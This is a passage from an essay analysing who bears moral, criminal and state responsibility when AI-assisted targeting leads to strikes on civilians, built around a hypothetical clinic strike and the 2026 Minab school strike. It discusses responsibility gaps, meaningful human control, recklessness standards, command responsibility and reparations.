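Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a distinct responsibility gap, because he regards responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of machine. On this view, what we can fairly demand of people changes as we learn how their tools fail. A reviewer who trusted an old entry might have had a good excuse before anyone had used such software, but the same excuse is much weaker after a widely reported strike on a school, even though the software is the same.

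This is a good account of how standards develop, but it may be little comfort to the families of the first victims, since the people who caused the deaths acted before the standard changed. Tigard can reply that new standards have always come too late for some people, with or without AI. In the depot case, he would probably be right that the software adds nothing mysterious, because the reviewer was misled by an old file, as people often were before AI.

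Simpson and Müller, whose work Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that there may sometimes be nobody to blame but deny that this is always a moral problem. Bridges occasionally collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society tolerates this if the risk is as low as technology allows and is fairly shared. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the dispute over AI is about what counts as a reasonable precaution. The comparison is also weaker in war, because the patients at the clinic bear the risk without getting any benefit, as people who cross a bridge do.

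Kiener (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. In the depot case, they could include the three participants, the author of the five-year rule, the official who bought the software and the engineers who sold it. This is plausible if responsibility means having to explain oneself, and an inquiry then has to get answers from all of them. But each of them may owe an explanation and still have a good excuse.

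These disagreements are partly older than AI. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025), trace them to a long-running dispute about the importance of reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If we think people are responsible only when facts about their knowledge and control make resentment appropriate, we will look for those facts in the depot case and may find a responsibility gap. If we think responsibility consists largely in our practice of responding to one another, we are more likely to think that the families' demand for an answer already makes someone responsible.

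### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody would clearly be responsible afterwards, someone could accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever autonomous weapons do. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a related proposal, which they call a moral gambit. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that they cannot foresee everything it will do. If they go ahead, they accept moral responsibility for the unforeseen results as well, hoping that none will be bad.

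Taddeo and Blanchard set strict conditions on the gambit. Nobody may order a person to take it, and those who take it must have full information about the risks and accept praise or blame as a judgement on their own character, not just on their office. Even under these conditions, Taddeo and Blanchard consider the gambit permissible only for non-lethal weapons.

Suppose the commander in the depot case had signed such a statement about the targeting software before the war. The families would know who has to answer to them, which is better than being sent from one office to another during an inquiry. But his signature does not show that he did anything wrong. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to repay it if the friend cannot, even though he did not borrow the money. Similarly, the commander has agreed to answer for the software, but he deserves blame only if it was wrong to risk using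 it.

His consent to the gambit may also not be free if refusing to sign would end his career. An officer who signs for hundreds of targets a week may soon treat the statement as a formality.

Those who sign may also face no consequences. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the drone strike in Kabul, for example, and officers risk little by accepting responsibility in an institution that behaves this way. But if the penalties for bad luck were severe, careful officers might refuse to sign, leaving the decisions to people who worry less.

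### Blaming the organisation

In the depot case, the relief office knew where the clinic was and the commander could stop the strike, but no individual had both the knowledge and the power to save the clinic. The command as a whole had both, so it is natural to blame the command.

List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and get evidence about its options, and controls which one it takes. A military command seems to qualify. It has procedures for gathering evidence and making decisions, and it could have connected its own lists. If it failed to do so for years, we can criticise it without claiming that the reviewer should have guessed. The case for group responsibility is weaker if the database, the software and the missile belong to separate agencies and a private company, because these organisations may cooperate on a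 strike without forming a single agent that could have made decisions.

Blaming an organisation has practical value because, unlike an individual, it can pay compensation, change the five-year rule and apologise with some authority long after the commander has retired. Miller, writing about autonomous weapons in 2025, similarly looks to collective moral responsibility and institutional design for a solution.

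The main objection to blaming the organisation is that it protects the people inside. Officials may prefer the finding that "the system failed" because nobody loses a job over it. No one can imprison an army, and if a court or parliament makes it pay, the money comes from taxpayers, most of whom had never heard of the depot. As Thompson warned, collective blame would also treat the person who wrote a bad rule the same as a clerk who complained about it.

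These are good reasons to look beyond the organisation, but they do not show that organisations are never to blame. An inquiry can name the person who rejected a proposal to connect the lists and also find that the command as a whole neglected civilian safety. It would be a mistake to blame the command in order to avoid looking for that person. In the depot case, if nobody proposed connecting the lists or had reason to, the command may be all that is left to blame, and blaming it would not protect anyone more culpable.

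### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who does not deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a complex automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

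The reviewer at the depot made the last detailed check in the log, so she is easy to blame for not asking for a newer image. The people who decided that an image on file was good enough do not appear in the log. If the command dismisses her and announces that it has dealt with the problem, the next reviewer will still get old images and the same instructions.

The opposite danger is that commanders blame the machine and no one is held accountable. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing risk to be that commanders will use AI systems as a pretext to give up their own responsibility for judgement. He links this risk to competition with technologically capable adversaries, which makes armed forces fear that hesitation is a weakness. In the depot case, the commander could say that he had only followed a recommendation that passed every check.

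The two dangers can occur together, because punishing a junior officer may satisfy the public enough that nobody questions the commander. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note a related concern, that people who cannot find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. To avoid both dangers, an inquiry could ask what information, time and authority each person had, and who decided that they would have no more. For the reviewer, the answers point to whoever wrote her instructions. If she had ignored a recent photograph of patients queuing outside the building, the answers would point to her, and it would be wrong to excuse her merely because she was junior.

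### Two conditions for meaningful human control

The arguments so far concern whom to blame after a strike. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed that designers should instead make sure beforehand that people have meaningful control over automated systems. Their two conditions for this control, tracking and tracing, apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures.

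Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and facts about its surroundings. If a building has become a clinic, that is an overwhelming reason not to destroy it, so the targeting process should produce a different result once the clinic opens. In the depot case, the ranking, review and approval would have been the same whether the building held patients or fuel drums. A person approved the strike, but by this standard the process was not under meaningful human control.

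Tracing means being able to link the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Nobody on the depot's targeting team met this condition. The database manager knew how old the entry was but not how the software used it. The supplier's engineers understood the software but had never seen the target data. The commander knew he was responsible but did not know how often old entries were wrong. Their combined knowledge might have been enough, but the condition requires one person to have the necessary understanding.

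The command could meet it by making one officer responsible for the whole targeting process. She would need to know which sources the software uses and which it leaves out, including the relief office's list. She would also need regular figures on how often entries of different ages are wrong, and practice with cases where the software's recommendation was wrong. The command would have to tell her plainly that she will answer for the results. It should also give her the power to suspend the list, since without it she would be a crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent.

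If the officer also had to understand each target, the condition would limit the pace of a campaign. At 20 minutes each, 90 targets would take 30 hours. A less strict reading requires only that she understand the system and its typical errors. But then an officer who knows that 3 per cent of old entries are wrong could approve the whole list and still satisfy the condition. Someone could be held responsible, but the clinic would be no safer. Only the tracking condition requires the process to detect the clinic.

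Himmelreich presents his definition as an alternative to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's. His requires only that the outcome depend on the commander's order, while theirs also requires the system to respond to moral reasons. Theirs is the more useful test for decision support, because a commander's order nearly always determines whether a strike takes place, even when he knows almost nothing about the target.

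Recent work extends this debate from autonomous weapons to other military AI. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their own will. For example, a commander might decide to destroy fuel stores but no building that civilians use, and have his staff test whether the software's recommendations respect both aims. If he gives the software only the first aim, approves whatever it recommends and so hits a clinic, it is hard to say that the strike carried out his will, even though he signed the order.

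## Criminal liability of operators and commanders

A criminal court has a narrower task than a philosopher or an inquiry. It must decide whether a particular person broke a particular law, including whether that person had the state of mind the offence requires.

### The duty to verify a target

The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the sides in a war to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as firing without aiming at a specific military objective. Under Article 57, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack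 if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

The United States has not ratified the Protocol. But Kumar (2026), of Human Rights Watch, writes in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the country accepts the general duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Kumar adds that since 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual has described a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

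What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A pilot under fire may have seconds to identify a target, while the planners of a strike on a fixed depot may have weeks. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* argues that the Minab strike is hard to reconcile with this duty, because the target was fixed and the school was visible in public satellite images. Feasibility also depends on rank. Kumar quotes commentators who point out that a step beyond a junior officer's authority may be feasible for a senior one. For example, the reviewer at the depot would need the head of her command to order new images of every old target in the region.

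A failure to verify violates the law of war, but it is not automatically a crime. The Protocol lists certain violations as grave breaches, which states must prosecute, and failing to take precautions is not among them. An individual is guilty of a war crime only if the violation was serious and the person had a guilty state of mind.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the rule on distinction. *When Intelligence Fails* treats the duty as objective, so a strike on a school is on its face a violation, whatever the planners believed. In the American view, according to the article, a strike based on a reasonable belief held in good faith does not violate the rule.

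### Judging a decision on what was known at the time

In late 1944, while retreating through Finnmark in northern Norway, the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to destroy the region's houses so that the Soviet army could not use them. He expected the Soviets to pursue him, but they did not. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this charge. They accepted that the destruction had turned out to be unnecessary, but found that he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that it was necessary.

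This principle, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but not if they decided without thinking. The judges described a commander who considered all the factors and existing possibilities before deciding, even if his conclusion was wrong.

What counts as available information is harder to settle. Kumar quotes the Law of War Manual as requiring decisions in good faith "based on the information available to them at the time". When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it referred to information from all sources that is reasonably available to the commander. The difference could decide the depot case, where a relief office in the same command had the clinic on its list. That list counts if the test includes information the commander could reasonably have obtained. If the test covers only the information the commander was given, an armed force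 can protect its commanders by giving them short summaries.

Software can add to the information available to planners. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the researcher Marta Bo notes that planners can choose which datasets the software uses, and that it can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if planners fed it outdated data, their failure to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. This would extend the duty to people who set up the system months before anyone chose a target.

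### Four states of mind

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind, and small differences between them can decide a case. The table applies them to an officer who approves the strike on the depot.

| State of mind | Meaning | The officer at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanting to bring about a result | He wants to destroy the clinic. |
| Knowledge | Being aware of a fact, or practically certain of a result | He wants to destroy only the pumps, but knows that the missile will destroy the clinic too. |
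| Recklessness | Consciously taking an unjustified risk that a harm will occur | He realises that one building may now be a clinic, has time to check, and approves the strike without doing so. |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | It never occurs to him that the building's use may have changed. |

Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires that the person be aware of the risk. Two officers might each dismiss a warning about an old image after three seconds. If one thinks "it's probably still a fuel store" and the other clicks out of habit, only the first is reckless, although their logs are identical. The risk must also be unjustified. An officer who knowingly relies on an old image to stop a missile launcher that is about to fire may have a good reason. A fuel depot will normally still be there the next day, so the officer could wait for a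 newer image.

### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

Article 85 of the Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully" and cause death or serious injury. The leading interpretation of that word comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo for almost two years. Kumar quotes the judges' statement that a "perpetrator who recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The judges held that negligence alone was not enough.

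The Galić case is useful authority, but its facts were very different from those of a mistaken strike. The judges found that Galić had ordered a campaign meant to terrorise civilians, so his conviction did not depend on recklessness. William Fenrick, a former prosecutor at the tribunal, described its standard as including "a high degree of recklessness", which suggests that not every conscious risk would be enough. Article 85 also sets a stricter test for indiscriminate attacks, which are grave breaches only if the attacker knows they will cause excessive civilian harm.

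The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), is stricter still. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. A person intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga held that foreseeing a possible result and accepting it was enough. Other ICC judges rejected that view in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, and the court has since followed the stricter reading.

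Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a building is a clinic, and approves a strike on it without checking. Under the Galić interpretation, a court could convict him if it found that he had no good reason to take the risk. Under Article 30 it probably could not, because he did not know that the building was a clinic and was not practically certain that the strike would kill patients.

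The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese argued in 1999 that international law allowed convictions for recklessness. Kumar quotes his example of a person who shells a town, taking "a high and unjustifiable risk" of killing civilians without wanting to kill them. She adds that the International Committee of the Red Cross also counts reckless acts as wilful, but acknowledges that some experts disagree. The moral case for including recklessness is strong, since an attacker who does not care whether he is hitting a hospital may be as dangerous as one who wants to. One objection is that commanders take some risk with civilian lives in almost every attack, and a vague test might lead courts to punish reasonable decisions that ended badly.

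The US military reads "willfully" to mean intentional or deliberate, according to Kumar. After the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the military said that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts. Kumar points out that this narrower reading would not protect an American officer before an international court.

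### Command responsibility and software

A commander can also be guilty because of what his subordinates did. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove the following about a military commander:

1. Forces under his effective command and control committed a crime that the ICC can try.
2. He knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or were about to.
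3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or stop it, or to report it to the authorities who could prosecute.
4. The crime resulted from his failure to control his forces properly.

A civilian superior is liable only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. *When Intelligence Fails* applies this test to commanders in general and concludes that Article 28 is unlikely to cover a failure to keep intelligence up to date. But military commanders are subject to the "should have known" test, which is easier to meet, so this reason for doubting their liability is weaker than the article suggests.

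A stronger reason for doubt is that Article 28 requires a crime by a subordinate, and an AI system cannot commit one. The ICC tries only human beings. A program that labels a clinic as a fuel store has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, and the commander cannot hand it over for prosecution. Legally, it is more like a faulty gunsight than a disobedient soldier. If the commander relies on software that he knows is unreliable, a court has to judge his own decision to attack, and the "should have known" test does not apply.

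Replacing people with software can narrow command responsibility. Suppose an analyst knowingly puts a clinic on the target list, hoping it will be bombed. If the strike goes ahead, her commander may be liable because he should have known what she was doing. If a program adds the same clinic by mistake, the analyst has committed no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

The same difficulty arises when a person makes the mistake. If the reviewer at the depot was merely careless, she committed no war crime, so her commander is not liable for failing to prevent one, however poorly he supervised her. He may still have broken his own duty under Article 57.

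### What each of four people knew

Suppose four people each know a different part of what went wrong at the depot. An imagery analyst thinks one building is probably a clinic but does not know about the strike. A reviewer sees a warning that the image is old and dismisses it. The commander has read the audit that found errors in 3 per cent of old entries, and he approves a list with 90 old entries. A civilian defence minister has demanded 1,000 targets a day and cut the staff who check them, although advisers told him that mistakes would increase.

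| Person | Missing knowledge | Guilty under Article 30? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? | Dereliction of duty under US military law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | That anyone planned a strike | No | Almost certainly not | Possibly, if she is in uniform and had a duty to report |
| Reviewer | What the building was | No | Possibly, if she was aware of the risk | Possibly |
| Commander | Which entries were wrong | Probably not | Possibly, if he had no good reason to skip the checks | Possibly |
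| Minister | Any particular target | No | Unlikely without closer involvement | No, because he is a civilian |

The last column refers to Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members. *When Intelligence Fails* considers dereliction of duty the most realistic charge for Minab. Prosecutors would have to prove that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and intentionally or negligently failed to perform it. They would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. The offence covers only service members, so neither a civilian intelligence analyst nor the minister could be charged with it.

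The analyst knew the most important fact, but failing to report it is not an attack. Criminal law generally punishes a failure to act only if the person had a legal duty to act. Even if she had a duty to report what she saw, she could not have knowingly helped to bomb a clinic, because she did not know that anyone planned to bomb the site.

The case against the reviewer depends on whether she understood the warning. If most of the targets she sees carry the same warning, she probably dismissed it out of habit, which suggests negligence. If she wrote to a colleague that "this might not be a fuel store any more", that message would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than the log entry.

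The commander's case is the hardest. A prosecutor might argue that he was aware his forces would hit a wrong target in the ordinary course of events, because there was about a 94 per cent chance of at least one mistake on his list. But the chance of error for the depot alone was 3 per cent, and a court would normally judge each attack separately. If courts combined the risks of separate attacks, almost any commander in a long war would be guilty.

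It would be fairer to consider how long checking would have taken. At ten minutes each, the 90 old entries would take 15 hours, or about two working days for one analyst. If the commander knew this and had no urgent reason to attack those sites first, a court could reasonably call the risk unjustified. It probably could not do so if the list consisted of mobile missile launchers that would be gone in an hour.

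Kumar sees a possible pattern of systematic recklessness behind the Minab strike. He points to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's removal of senior military lawyers, his call for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and the cuts to staff who worked on civilian harm. This evidence is relevant to whether leaders knowingly increased the risk to civilians, but a prosecutor would have to connect it to this strike, and Kumar calls Hegseth's own role an open question.

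A defence minister might be liable under command responsibility if commanders under him committed war crimes. An American defence secretary is a civilian, but he is in the chain of command between the president and the regional commands, so prosecutors could argue that he was effectively acting as a military commander. On the question of knowledge, they would then only have to prove that he should have known about the crimes. They would still have to show that a subordinate committed a crime. The commander's approval of unchecked targets may qualify if recklessness is enough for a war crime, but otherwise the cases against both the commander and the secretary probably fail.

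A court cannot solve this by combining the analyst's knowledge with the commander's power. It can hold people jointly liable when they share a criminal plan, but these four had no such plan.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The most detailed public finding on criminal responsibility for Minab comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on the Islamic Republic of Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022. Its three members are experts who do not represent any government. In a report published on 17 September 2026 (A/HRC/63/61), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and concluded that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Both quotations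 are taken from *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on a site that campaigns against war.

"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than a conviction requires. UN inquiries normally consider it met if reliable information would lead an ordinarily careful person to believe that something happened. ICC judges use the same phrase when deciding whether to issue an arrest warrant, but they need "substantial grounds" to send a case to trial and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran had already applied the lower standard to the Iranian government, for example in its March 2025 report on the crackdown against protesters.

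The mission interviewed 73 people for the whole 2026 report, most of which concerns Iran's treatment of its own people. It also examined satellite images, videos, photographs and missile fragments. It counted seven explosions across the school and the naval base, with direct hits on the centre of the school, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). It concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and so had not been hit by a missile aimed at the base.

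This does not mean that anyone intended to hit a school, because planners relying on outdated intelligence would also have aimed at the centre of the building. Anzalone writes that the US "intentionally targeted" a school building, which is true only in the sense that somebody aimed at that building. The mission itself reported that outdated intelligence and other verification failures were the most likely explanation, and that credible civil society organisations agreed.

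The mission had no access to American records. It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to the newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). It therefore had to infer a state of mind from the circumstances, as courts do. Kumar cites *Delalić*, a 1998 judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal that allowed judges to infer intention from the foreseeability of death or from an excessive risk. At Minab, the inference is roughly that someone selected the building, that a basic check would have revealed a school, and that a force with such good intelligence must have known the danger of skipping that check.

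The last step is the weakest. The playground and painted walls are evidence of what a person would have seen in a recent image, but if nobody looked at one, they are not evidence that anybody was aware of the risk. Recklessness is also an individual's state of mind, and the mission attributed it to "the US". That may be enough for a finding about a state, but a prosecutor would have to name a person and prove what that person knew. The alerts in the target databases, which commanders reportedly ignored, would be much better evidence if investigators could confirm who saw them.

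The mission found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and that the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. If an officer recognised the school after the first explosion and could still have stopped the second missile, he would have had knowledge, which could satisfy even Article 30. There is no public evidence that anyone was in this position.

An attack with a guided missile that hits the middle of a building can still be indiscriminate. Under Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, and the school was not one. The mission could then treat the reckless failure to verify the target as the reason the attack broke this rule. It had found a different crime, "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object", for an Israeli strike in June 2025, according to Center for Human Rights in Iran's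 *UN Fact-Finding Mission Warns Iran’s Human Rights Crisis Could Worsen* (2026). The distinction suggests that the mission did not think the Americans knew they were attacking a school.

The mission also accused the US of a war crime in Lamerd, where missiles on the same day scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 people. US Central Command denies responsibility for that strike. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a White House spokesperson dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense" and that the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Neither statement addressed the evidence about Minab.

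### Doubts about the finding

Rona (2026), a legal specialist, writes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case that the US committed war crimes, though he finds that its report convincingly establishes the Iranian government's crimes against humanity. A fuller case on Minab would need to explain which facts distinguish recklessness from very serious negligence, because the failure to check an old file is consistent with either.

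Bo thinks this step is easier. She agrees that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. At Minab, she writes, the violation was so apparent and its result so foreseeable that it would be hard to argue that those responsible did not at least consciously accept the risk. *When Intelligence Fails* concludes nearly the opposite about the Rome Statute. It holds that an error from an old database falls well short of intent if nobody in the targeting chain knew about the school.

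Much of this disagreement comes from the different legal tests. Bo allows for recklessness, while the other article applies Article 30. The other article was also written in March, before the reports of ignored warnings. More than 100 US-based experts were more cautious in an April statement on Just Security. They considered the strike a likely violation of international humanitarian law, and said it could also be a war crime if evidence emerged that those responsible were reckless.

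*The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026), published two days before the mission's report, argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack that kills civilians. This is right about most strikes, because a photograph of a ruined building cannot show what an officer knew or whether he had time to check. Nasu (2025) draws a related distinction between the use of targeting law by courts and its operational use, which relies on training and supervision to build the law's principles into military practice. A rule can guide a planner well even if outsiders find it hard to apply afterwards.

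But the mission's report came more than six months after the strike, and the general investigating the strike for the Pentagon had reportedly finished in April. By then, the lack of clarity was due at least as much to official secrecy as to the law. Outsiders should be careful about calling anyone guilty on incomplete evidence, but a government that withholds the evidence cannot reasonably expect them to say nothing.

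In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence on whether the strike violated humanitarian law. Their separate article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, addressed American accountability. The separation is useful because the evidence for a violation is much stronger than the evidence against any individual. Satellite images can help prove that the building was a school and that a feasible check would have revealed it, but only records or testimony from inside the American military are likely to show who recognised the risk.

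### Which courts could hear a case

The mission's report is not legally binding, though prosecutors could use its findings. The ICC can normally try a person only for crimes committed on the territory of a member state or by a member state's national. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court anyway, but the United States could veto the referral.

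Iran could accept the ICC's jurisdiction for a limited period that includes February 2026, without joining the court, by making a declaration under Article 12 of the Rome Statute. But the prosecutor could then also investigate crimes by Iranian officials during that period, and the mission has accused Iranian security forces of murder and torture. Even with jurisdiction, the ICC would have to leave the case to the United States if American authorities were genuinely investigating or prosecuting the same people. Its judges would also have to apply Article 30, which is the hardest test for prosecutors to meet in a case of mistaken identity.

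Iranian courts could try Americans for a crime on Iranian territory, but they are unlikely to get custody of a suspect or convince other countries that the trial was fair. Suspects could also be tried elsewhere, because states that have joined Protocol I must search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. A retired officer who travelled to Europe might therefore face arrest. Prosecutors would need evidence that the Pentagon holds, and would face claims of immunity. Serving heads of state and foreign ministers are immune from foreign criminal courts while in office. States disagree about how far immunity protects other officials charged with war crimes.

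American authorities are in the best position to prosecute because they have the suspects and the records. But military law does not define specific war crimes. Prosecutors normally charge service members with ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter, which suit a soldier who shoots a prisoner better than a planner who relies on a bad file. Kumar reports that Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who is generally sceptical that mistaken strikes are unlawful, compared this difficulty to forcing "a square peg through a round hole".

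Civilian courts could apply the federal War Crimes Act, which covers soldiers and civilians. *When Intelligence Fails* notes that the Act punishes murder and the intentional infliction of serious injury, among other acts, but excludes collateral damage and harm from a lawful attack. The Act also allows the Secretaries of Defense and State to give the Justice Department their views on a possible prosecution, even though a case about Minab might involve the Defense Secretary's own decisions.

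The precedents are not encouraging for prosecutors. Kumar writes that US inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes. After a US strike on a Syrian mosque killed 38 people, a UN commission found that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions, but the US found no one at fault.

Dereliction of duty remains the easiest charge to prove, but it carries much lighter penalties than murder and would not describe what happened to the children. A commander would also have to decide to bring the charge. Prosecutors normally have five years to charge this offence, so the deadline for the Minab strike would be the end of February 2031.

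## Liability of states and suppliers

A state can owe reparation for a strike even if no court convicts anyone. Claimants can also sue suppliers for damages without proving a crime. In both cases a claimant usually has less to prove than a prosecutor, but may struggle to find a court that will hear the claim.

### Conduct and breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the main rules on state responsibility in 2001. Courts treat most of them as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Article 2, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), defines an internationally wrongful act as an action or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations.

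The first condition is easy to meet in a strike by regular armed forces. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank or function. Article 7 extends this to people who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The analyst, the reviewer, the commander and the minister in the depot case all act for the same state, so an investigator does not have to divide responsibility for the strike among them. The state also cannot excuse itself by showing that the reviewer broke an internal rule, or that everyone obeyed the rules, because under Article 3 its own law does not decide whether it has broken international law.

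According to the International Law Commission (2001), whether the second condition, a breach, is met depends first on what the obligation requires. Its articles do not add a general requirement of intent or negligence, and they allow a wrongful act to consist of several actions and omissions together. If the duty is to do everything feasible to verify a target, the test is whether the armed force as a whole did so.

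This makes the case of the careful reviewer and commander much easier to resolve. Each had an excuse, but a relief office in the same command had the clinic on its list. If comparing the two lists was feasible, the state breached its duty, even if no individual was to blame for the omission. Pacholska (2022) similarly argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that some military AI complicates individual responsibility but raises no unique problem for state responsibility. In March, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch (2026) also said that the violation in Minab could not be reduced to a "blameless mistake", even if nobody had deliberately targeted children.

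A state responsible for a breach must make full reparation. The clinic's patients cannot be brought back to life, so reparation would mean compensation and an acknowledgement of the breach, perhaps with an apology. The state may also have to offer assurances that it will not repeat the act, for example by requiring staff to compare the lists. The UN mission on Iran urged the United States to compensate victims and prevent a recurrence, according to UN News' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

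The United States has previously made voluntary payments after mistaken attacks without accepting legal liability. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655, at $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. In 1999 it paid $4.5 million to the victims of the Belgrade embassy bombing and their families.

### Where knowledge still matters

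The duty to verify a target depends on what was feasible, which depends partly on the information available. If the clinic had opened an hour before the missile arrived, the state might not have breached any obligation. The American view that a reasonable mistake in good faith does not violate the rule on distinction would also make knowledge relevant, since a state could defend itself by showing what its officers believed.

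Outsiders seldom have direct evidence of what a state knew. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, faced this problem in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters had struck two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. The court did not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred from Albania's close watch over the strait that the Albanian government must have known about them. It held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships. Because Albania had exclusive control of the area, the court allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but it held that control alone neither proved knowledge nor shifted the burden of proof.

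A state controls its target database even more closely than a strait. By the same reasoning, if the Pentagon refused to produce its own images, a court could draw inferences from public satellite images showing a playground. It could not, however, infer from secrecy alone that a particular warning had reached Central Command.

Under Article 16, a state that helps another commit a wrongful act, for example by supplying an airfield or target data, is responsible for that help only if it knows the circumstances of the act. An ally that passed on the depot's coordinates without knowing about the clinic would probably not be responsible for assisting the strike.

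A state might instead argue that an unforeseeable software failure caused the strike. Article 23 excuses a breach caused by an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, but only if the event made compliance materially impossible. The excuse also fails if the state contributed to the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state whose armed forces chose the software and could have checked its output would rarely qualify.

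Responsibility can also begin before anyone uses the software. According to a summary by the Asser Institute, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2023) considers states' failures to ensure that systems comply with international law when developing or buying them. A ministry that bought a ranking tool without checking whether it showed the age of its data might be at fault months before the strike. But a bad purchase is not necessarily a breach, so a claimant would still have to identify an obligation that applied at that stage.

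### Adding up what employees know

The depot's analyst knew about the clinic, and the commander ordered the strike. The collective knowledge doctrine in American corporate criminal law offers a way to combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's order.

The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports at the time, and a jury convicted it. The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both.

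The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies should not escape liability by dividing knowledge among departments. But the offence also required the bank to have acted wilfully, which combining the departments' knowledge did not prove. The jury could infer wilfulness from the bank's "flagrant indifference" to its reporting duties.

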